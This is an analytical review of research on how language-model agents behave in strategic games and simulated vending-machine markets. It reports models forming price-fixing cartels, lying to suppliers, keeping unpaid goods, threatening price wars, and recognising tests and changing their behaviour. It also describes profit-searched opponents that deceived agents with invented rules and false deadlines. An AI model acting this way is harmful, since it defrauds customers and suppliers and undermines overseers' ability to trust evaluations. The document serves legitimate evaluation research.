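Arumugam and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the auction, both negotiation games and Kuhn poker, a three-card game. The first three numeric columns show exploitability (lower is better), and the last shows the change in the overall safety score (higher is better).

| Game and model | Untrained | After imitation | After SEPO | Safety score, untrained to SEPO |
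|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | +0.76 to +0.77 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 | −13.11 to −1.85 |
| Auction, Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 | −2.05 to −0.90 |
| Auction, Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 | −2.86 to −1.20 |
| Single-item negotiation, Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 | −1.32 to −2.01 |
| Single-item negotiation, Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 | −4.98 to −0.74 |
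| Multi-item negotiation, Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 | −0.32 to +2.19 |
| Multi-item negotiation, Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 | −1.28 to −1.97 |
| Kuhn poker, Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −1.40 to −0.38 |
| Kuhn poker, Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 | −3.69 to −1.71 |

Exploitability after SEPO is lower than in the untrained model in five of the ten pairs, higher in four and unchanged in one. It is lower than after both earlier stages in only three, all with Qwen. One of these is the single-item negotiation, where Qwen's score of zero probably means it refused every deal with a hard bargainer. Another is poker, where the score of zero comes from an intermediate version of the model. By the end of training, Qwen's exploitability had risen to 0.847, above the untrained model's 0.705.

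The most convincing improvement is Qwen's in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a constant defector, the untrained model's gap was 5.000 per round, which means it cooperated in all eight rounds. The gap fell to 3.125 after imitation, equivalent to five cooperative moves on average, and to 1.250 after SEPO, equivalent to two, one more than tit-for-tat makes. Qwen's payoff against the training opponents also rose, from 1.641 to 2.379 per round. Imitation and ordinary reward training could explain all of this, since a model can learn to stop cooperating with defectors simply because defecting earns a higher payoff.

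The highest safety score, +2.19 for Gemma in the multi-item negotiation, is weak evidence of reduced harm. Gemma's payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93, but its exploitability also rose slightly, and the breakdown rate fell only from 0.70 to 0.60. The higher score must come mostly from the larger payoff, unless the unpublished collusion term changed a great deal.

Imitation did far more damage in this game, raising Gemma's exploitability from 0.06 to 6.03. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this increase to the model learning to concede on every item. In the table, imitation increased exploitability in only five of ten pairs and reduced it in four, although they claim that it consistently makes models more exploitable.

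### Claims that the tables do not support

The main text reports only one negotiation game for each model, the multi-item game for Gemma and the single-item game for Qwen. Arumugam and colleagues explain that the untrained Gemma already played the single-item game well, and that Qwen often failed to write multi-item demands in the required format. These explanations are reasonable, but the two combinations of model and game left to the appendix are the only two in which the safety score fell.

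Gemma's safety scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma differ between the text and the tables. In the text, imitation raises the score from −0.297 to −0.048, and all of Gemma's scores in this game are negative. In the main results table, imitation lowers the score from +0.761 to +0.455, and SEPO then raises it to +0.772. If the table is right, the score after SEPO is almost the same as the untrained model's, and the text is wrong that +2.19 is the only positive safety score in the study.

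The paper also says that only Gemma after SEPO has a positive normalized relative advantage (how far an agent outscores its opponents) in any negotiation. In the appendix, however, Qwen has a value of +0.12 in the multi-item game, both before training and after imitation.

The safety score for Kuhn poker depends only on payoff and exploitability, so it should be straightforward to check. All eight poker scores are lower than the formula gives. Gemma's score after imitation is −0.931 when it should be about zero, and the other seven are too low by between 0.6 and 3.4 points.

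Zero exploitability in poker doesn't show that the models learned the equilibrium strategy either, because the exploit pool contains only an approximate equilibrium player and one that always bets. In this game, each player antes one chip and gets a jack, queen or king, followed by a single round of betting. An agent that never bets first, calls with a king or queen and folds a jack would win a third of a chip per hand on average against the constant bettor. It would also do as well against an exact equilibrium player as an equilibrium strategy would. But an opponent that noticed its habits could bet only with kings, and the agent would then lose a sixth of a chip per hand on average when it acts first.

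The paper also contradicts itself on the number of attempts per opponent, giving two in the text and four in the table of settings. With only two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation turns every gap in reward into the same pair of values, so the model can't learn that some mistakes are worse than others.

### Opponents trained for profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) searched for opponents that earn as much as possible from a particular agent, rather than using a fixed opponent, which keeps playing the same way even when it earns nothing. They used GPT-5.2 as the opponent and had a program write variants of its instructions, try each variant in several games, keep the most profitable ones and vary those again. The search used no examples of attacks and no feedback except profit.

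In the bargaining game, two players split 100 points and each has costs of 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 40. If they don't agree, both get zero. The table shows average profits over 20 games.

| Agent tested | Opponent's profit before the search | Opponent's profit after the search | Agent's profit after the search | Agent's profit with protective rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | +7.0 |
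| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | +5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | +1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | +4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | +9.3 |

Before the search, the opponent took about half the surplus from every agent. Afterwards, all six agents lost money on average, although each could have avoided this by refusing to deal. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points per deal, which makes it less robust than the opponent's 39.1 points alone would suggest. The two sides' profits add up to an average of 26 points per game and each deal creates 40, so GPT-5.2 must have made deals in 13 of the 20 games.

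The search also increased the opponent's profit in an auction, a sale and a game about funding a shared project. The successful opponents used hard bargaining and deception, such as invented rules, false deadlines and claims of official authority. SEPO's scripted opponents send no messages, so they can't deceive an agent this way. An agent could have zero exploitability against them and still accept a ruinous deal from an opponent that lies about the rules.

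Wang and colleagues also used the worst games to protect the agents. Each agent summarised its mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers added to its prompt. All six agents then made a profit on average, but only against the same opponent that had produced those games. When the researchers searched for new opponents, preliminary results showed that the protection held up in most settings, but a minority of settings needed further rounds of attack and repair.

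### Training that rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues have tested a trained agent against opponents that learn. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that changes how much credit each move gets. An agent's advantage, $A^1_t$, measures how much better than expected things went for it after its move in round $t$, and $A^2_t$ is the same quantity for its partner. Ordinary training uses only the first. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

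$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k.$$

The sum measures how well the agent has done recently, with less weight on older rounds. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. The term encourages moves that help the partner when the agent has been doing well and moves that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly, an effect similar to tit-for-tat.

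With this term, Qwen 2.5 7B agents averaged 2.96 points per round against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation gives 3. Without it, all training runs ended in mutual defection at 1 point. The SEPO study lacks this comparison with reward-only training. The researchers then froze the trained agents and trained new opponents against them in a game with messages. The opponents learned to cooperate because they couldn't earn more by exploiting the agents.

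Training these agents to resist exploitation didn't stop them from exploiting trusting partners. In an item-splitting game without messages, they earned 134 points against unconditional cooperators, who got 103. Two unconditional cooperators playing each other would have earned about 128 each. The method is also unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down.

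### Evidence of a changed disposition

To show that training changed an agent's disposition, researchers need evidence that the behaviour carries over to opponents and situations the agent did not meet in training. Arumugam and colleagues list payoff against unfamiliar opponents as a measure but publish no results for it.

Bargaining skill can carry over to new counterparts. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that kept its advantage against stronger, unfamiliar and hostile counterparts. It obtained more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. But this is evidence of skill at taking surplus, and restraint might not transfer in the same way.

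Evidence that training on games improves moral behaviour elsewhere is mixed. *Pedagogical Games* reports that a model trained with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated settings. The improvement followed training on repeated public goods games, but not on two-player reciprocity games, which include the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. *GTAlign* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's rewards fluctuated widely and never settled when it was trained directly on a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a bargaining game and a signalling game. The paper also found no systematic transfer to mathematics problems, but these are a poor test of how an agent treats others.

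A convincing study would train several agents with the safety penalties and several without, choose the final versions using one set of opponents, and test them on another. The test set should include opponents newly trained against each finished agent, since these can find weaknesses that scripted opponents miss. It should also include trusting partners that never retaliate, and the agent should be told how much it could gain by exploiting them. If the penalised agents show more restraint with these partners, although training never rewarded it, a changed disposition becomes a more likely explanation than practice against known opponents.

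Researchers should also take agents trained to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and test them as bidders in a repeated auction. An agent that has learned to return any favour may help its rival keep bids low, while one that has learned to avoid harming others should keep bidding competitively.

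## Whether play in small games predicts conduct in richer markets

A developer who tests an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually wants to know how it will behave in other settings, such as a market with suppliers, customers and rivals. The test is unlikely to predict that behavior if a model's play in one small game doesn't even predict its play in another, so it makes sense to compare small games first.

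### Agreement between games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso found that a model's cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining. Models that cooperated often and models that cooperated rarely all demanded between 32% and 51% of the sum. He concludes that cooperativeness and hard bargaining are independent traits.

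His own figures are consistent with a weak link between cooperation and modest demands. Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative in the study, demanded 32 to 41%, the lower part of the range. OpenAI's newest models, among the least cooperative, demanded more. A modest demand may also reflect caution instead of generosity. If two players each ask for 40%, they are sure of a deal but leave a fifth of the sum unclaimed.

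Models that cooperated more also tended to score higher on trust. In a trust game, one player sends money, which is tripled before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return. Affonso's trust index ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano, the least cooperative model, to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most cooperative. So his games seem to rank models similarly when they pose similar problems, and bargaining poses a different one.

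Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tried to forecast behaviour directly. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. Their method uses a model's choices in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict its behaviour in scenarios held back from the calibration. They measured accuracy with

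$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is what the model did in scenario $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast and $\bar{y}$ is the average over scenarios. A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The method scored 0.51 on average and up to 0.70.

That is useful for so few scenarios, but it leaves about half the variance unexplained. The typical error is still $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$ times the error from guessing the average. If a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the forecasts would typically miss by 21 points. At the best score of 0.70, they would miss by about 16 points.

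These are also forecasts from games to other games, so they don't show that anything carries over to a market, where the agent has far more options and a bad outcome may be rare. Za and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families, so a company that adds such a line to its agent's prompt may invalidate a forecast made without it.

### Matrix games inside serious stories

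A test can get closer to real decisions by keeping the payoffs of a small game and putting them in a realistic story. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,535 stories based on the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-5.1 picked out the 604 of the repository's 1,612 risks that involve several actors responding to each other, matched them to six two-player games, wrote the stories and filtered out the weak ones.

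In one story, the player is a defence minister who must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The story describes the four possible outcomes in words, and they have the same order of preference as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

Each model made one choice as each player, and the researchers combined the two choices into an outcome. They counted the outcome as socially best if it gave the two players the highest total payoff. The table shows the average for 15 models.

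| Game | The problem it poses | Stories | Socially best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting, but both lose if both defect | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | A joint project pays best but fails if either player opts for safety | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
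| Battle of the Sexes | Both must pick the same option, but they prefer different ones | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | Both prefer the same outcome | 28 | 100% |

Models reached the socially best outcome 61% of the time. Cobben and colleagues are too harsh in describing the other 39% as failures to choose socially beneficial actions. Nearly a fifth of those cases come from Coordination and Battle of the Sexes, where two well-meaning players who can't talk may pick different options. The 47% success rate in Battle of the Sexes is about what players would achieve by tossing coins.

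Like the bare Prisoner's Dilemma, the measure also leaves out everyone except the two players, because it adds up only their payoffs. If the players in a story were rival firms, a price-fixing agreement could count as the socially best outcome.

Seven of the models also appear in Affonso's study, so we can compare their results. His rates cover ten cooperation games, most lasting ten rounds.

| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's repeated games | Socially best outcome in Prisoner's Dilemma stories |
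|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69–72% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 84% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 49% |

The Claude models do well in both columns, but the order of the other models differs between the two. Both Gemini models cooperated far more than Llama and the small GPT-5 models in the repeated games and far less in the stories. The rank correlation among those five models is −0.5.

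Part of the reversal makes sense because each story involves a single decision, so, as in the last round of a repeated game, no retaliation can follow. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of Affonso's games, which predicts its 9% cooperation rate in the stories much better than its overall rate in the games does. This doesn't explain GPT-5 Nano's results, since it almost never cooperated in any round but did so in about half the stories.

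The story probably explains much of the rest. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models defected, which is the equilibrium choice, 91% of the time on average. Adding numbers to the stories had a smaller effect in the same direction, making socially best outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken 10.6 percentage points less common. The rate fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and three other models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

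### What a story adds and what it hides

A serious story makes the test more relevant, because companies will not deploy agents to choose between options J and F, and it may also make the test less obvious. Another language model reviewed the reasoning of ten of the models and found that they recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it in only 0.34% of samples, although such checks can miss cases.

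The drawback is that the tester has less control over what the model is responding to. In the weapons story, the public fears that the country might unleash technology it can't control, and the two options are in effect "be careful" and "don't be careful". A model that has learned to favour caution about weapons can pick the first without considering the payoffs. Its choice would then be weak evidence of how it treats a rival when the selfish option looks harmless, such as cutting a price. A tester could check this by rewriting some stories so that limiting the weapons leaves both sides worse off. A model that still limits them is probably responding to the wording.

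GPT-5.1 also wrote the stories, judged their quality and took the test. Two people sorted a sample of 30 stories into the six games and agreed on 26. This is evidence that the stories have the structure of the games, but not that they are realistic.

### Changing the rules of a story

Cobben and colleagues also added five kinds of rule to the stories and tested six models on them. Without an added rule, the models reached the socially best outcome 62% of the time. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each player raised that rate by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3.

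This mediator only recommends a move, whereas the one in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment played the move for anyone who delegated to it. A recommendation can't make cooperation the better choice for a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Any improvement there must come from models following the advice against their own interest. That willingness helps if the adviser is trustworthy, but it would also make the models easy to steer with bad advice.

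In Chicken, some of the rules made outcomes worse. The share of games in which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with non-binding messages. A model's best reply to an assurance that the other side will swerve is to go straight, so if both models receive that assurance, they crash. An assurance that helps in one game can therefore make outcomes worse in another, which a tester who had studied only the Prisoner's Dilemma would not have expected.

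### A market of vending machines

Vending-Bench, by the AI safety company Andon Labs, is much closer to a market. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Its score is the money in its account at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

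The Arena combines parts of all three small games. Keeping an agreed price resembles cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, rivals can collude against customers as bidders can against a seller, and agents negotiate with suppliers in free text. But nobody can calculate the best strategy in the Arena.

| Result published in 2026 | Models | Price fixing |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and recruited the other three |
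| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Only Fable 5 proposed it; Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three agreed on a minimum price, which Sol broke at once |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

Inc. is the source for the February line-up. Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, reports that all three rivals joined. Futurism also describes a cartel that Claude organised.

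In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Its source is a post by Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs' later results are consistent with its account.

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and showed none of their other deceptive behaviour. In one game it agreed to collude and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price, the same kind of threat that sustains low bids in a repeated auction.

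Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena games, in which Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. It had called price fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered presenting an agreement as market stabilisation. It still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Counting agreements can also miss collusion. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 refused one invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices, so customers would pay the same high price as if it had accepted.

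### A price floor that lasted less than a day

The July game shows why a broken promise is hard to score. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol then charged $2.14.

Suppose the three machines would share customers equally at $2.15, and the cheapest machine would take them all. Keeping to the agreement then earns 65 cents on a third of the sales, while undercutting earns 64 cents on every sale, almost three times as much. If undercutting started a permanent price war that wiped out all profit, the formula from the Prisoner's Dilemma would give

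$$\delta \ge \frac{3 \times 0.64 - 0.65}{3 \times 0.64} \approx 0.66.$$

When machines can change their prices daily over a year, the next day matters almost as much as the present one. The threat of a price war should therefore have been enough to keep the price floor in place for most of the year, but Sol gave up the floor immediately.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the same account, reports that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it to the simulated management, calling the move competitive and not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it, but management never intervened in anything.

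Opus 5 broke far more agreements than Sol, although Sol's betrayal became the best-known moment of the experiment. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports 11 broken agreements for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many agreements each model made, because a model that makes more agreements has more chances to break them.

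Breaking a price agreement would lower Opus 5's score for trustworthiness, but it also helps customers, so it might improve the model's score on harm to third parties. The models' willingness to make such agreements is clearer evidence of a problem.

Press accounts also overstate how profitable this conduct was. Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 is its solo score on Andon Labs' leaderboard, so a cartel can't have produced it. Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both present it as the result of competing with other models.

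### From collusion to lying

In September, the pattern changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had started or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. Opus 5.5 considered colluding roughly thirty times across its runs and decided against it each time. If the two models had been equally prone to collude, a split this clean would have had a 1 in 210 chance. The models faced different rivals, but Opus 5.5's repeated refusals suggest that a lack of willing partners does not fully explain why it never colluded.

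But Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. In one solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it never paid for. GPT-6 Astra, from the same generation, never lied.

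Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. The rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. It probably misses some lies, but it makes the reported ones fairly convincing.

### Profit instructions, few runs and suspicion

These results depend heavily on the set-up. The agents' task is to make as much money as they can, and in the July game the only authority they could complain to did nothing. A company that deployed such an agent could add rules, spending limits and a human who reads its emails. Vending-Bench therefore shows what models do for profit with little to stop them, but it doesn't measure how often they would misbehave in an ordinary business.

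The samples are also small. Andon Labs had only five games, so it ran 24 more business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal, but its emails were also more often about coordinating.

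Many of the models knew or suspected that the market was simulated. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it feared a penalty built into the simulation, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics when it refused. A refusal based on fear of a penalty may disappear in a market where the agent expects nobody to check.

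Suspicion can distort ordinary business decisions too. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper on the benchmark, including how the benchmark models demand for each product. It suspected that failing suppliers were a trap and that complaints were exam questions. It placed small orders, missed bulk discounts and came twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, because the benchmark does include dishonest and failing suppliers. A longer and richer simulation therefore doesn't stop models from recognising tests, and may give them more clues.

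Tests that use real trade avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's Project Deal used real goods, and Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* now has models invent businesses and compete for profit in the real world. The businesses in early listings had each made between zero and four sales and were all losing money, so they provide little evidence yet about how successful agents treat rivals.

### What the small games would have predicted

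The four models in the February cartel had very different records in small games.

| Model | Repeated games | Prisoner's Dilemma stories | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 71.5% cooperation | Not tested | Organised the cartel |
| Opus 4.5 | 69–72% cooperation | 98% | Joined |
| GPT-5.2 | Defected almost always in a single round | 59% | Joined |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% cooperation, 0% in the last round | 9% | Joined |

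Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored very differently on the stories, but both joined the cartel. The repeated games were a somewhat better guide, if we read a high cooperation rate as a warning about markets. Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of the 25 models Affonso tested, and a price floor is cooperation between sellers. But this is one cartel, and GPT-5.2 also joined it despite its strong tendency to defect in single rounds.

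The negotiation games predicted lying better than the Prisoner's Dilemma predicted collusion. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues had models haggle with private information, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest honesty score, and it also lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench. The two settings match only partially, because all five models in the study, including GPT-5.2, were misleading on average. The results therefore gave no reason to expect that GPT-5.5 would quote real prices to its suppliers.

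Small pricing games without messages probably understated the danger of collusion. Tran and Yu found that only one of their nine prompted models punished price cuts, and even that one rarely reached cartel-like prices. Arena models can propose a price, ask for confirmation and threaten retaliation in messages, so they avoid most of the difficulty of colluding by observation alone.

The most reliable lesson from the small games may be that their results soon go out of date. Affonso found that cooperation rose or fell sharply between successive versions of a model. Behavior in a market was similarly unstable between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, which came out close together but differed in whether they lied.

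### Measuring properties instead

Some researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, doubt that more experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma will help. They argue that cooperation in such a simple setting is weak evidence of cooperation in complex ones, where it is hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Models are also sensitive to wording, have been trained on text about the classic games and may recognise the test. A model that plays poorly can be mistaken for a cooperative one because it can't work out how to exploit anyone.

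Much of the evidence supports them. GPT-5 Nano's results of 2% in one test of cooperation and 49% in another show the sensitivity to context they describe. Their point about weak strategic ability is now less convincing, because models that organise cartels, threaten price wars and invent quotes for leverage are pursuing a goal quite effectively.

One proposal is to study properties of agents instead of counting cooperative outcomes. Trustworthiness, for example, is the tendency to keep commitments even when this leaves the agent worse off. Exploitability, as the proposal defines it, also covers whether an agent protects itself. Consistency means responding in the same way to the same strategic structure. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks, and separately work out how it affects outcomes when agents interact. The proposal doesn't label any property good or bad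 in itself, since that judgment depends on the agent's other properties and where it works. In the vending-machine cartels, for instance, a trustworthy agent makes a better cartel member.

These properties, however, may be no more stable than cooperation rates. In Shi and colleagues' group games, Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its commitments in one game and 61.9% of them in another. A single trustworthiness score for the model would hide this difference. The proposal's supporters acknowledge a related risk, that the results may depend on how researchers define each property.

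Small games are also a good place to measure such properties, because an experimenter can change one thing at a time. Models often cooperate more with copies of themselves, for example, but Za and colleagues found that they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own. The models cooperated because they expected the partner to choose as they did, not out of loyalty to their own kind.

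This expectation could matter if a player treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. Suppose the player expects its partner to make the same choice with probability $q$. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is worth $3q$ on average and defecting is worth $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$, so cooperating looks better when $q$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. This matters for markets in which many companies use the same model, and for tests in which a model plays only itself. In the stories that Cobben and colleagues used, socially best outcomes were 6 points less common when different models met. Researchers could not have isolated this cause from a year of vending-machine emails.

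Small games are also cheaper to run than richer simulated markets. Andon Labs paid $104 in fees for one simulated year with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5 colluded in 75% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 33%. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference that large, a tester would need about 22 runs of each model, which would cost over $10,000 per model at Opus 5.5's price.

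Researchers could combine the two approaches by using the games to make predictions and the market to test them. They could measure how often a dozen current models keep promises that lower their own score, return favours and decline to harm an outsider in small games. Before running each model in the Arena, they would publish a forecast of how often it will propose, accept and keep to cartels, and how often it will lie to suppliers. If models that return every favour also join more cartels, while those that avoid harming outsiders refuse them, play in the small games will have predicted conduct that matters to customers.
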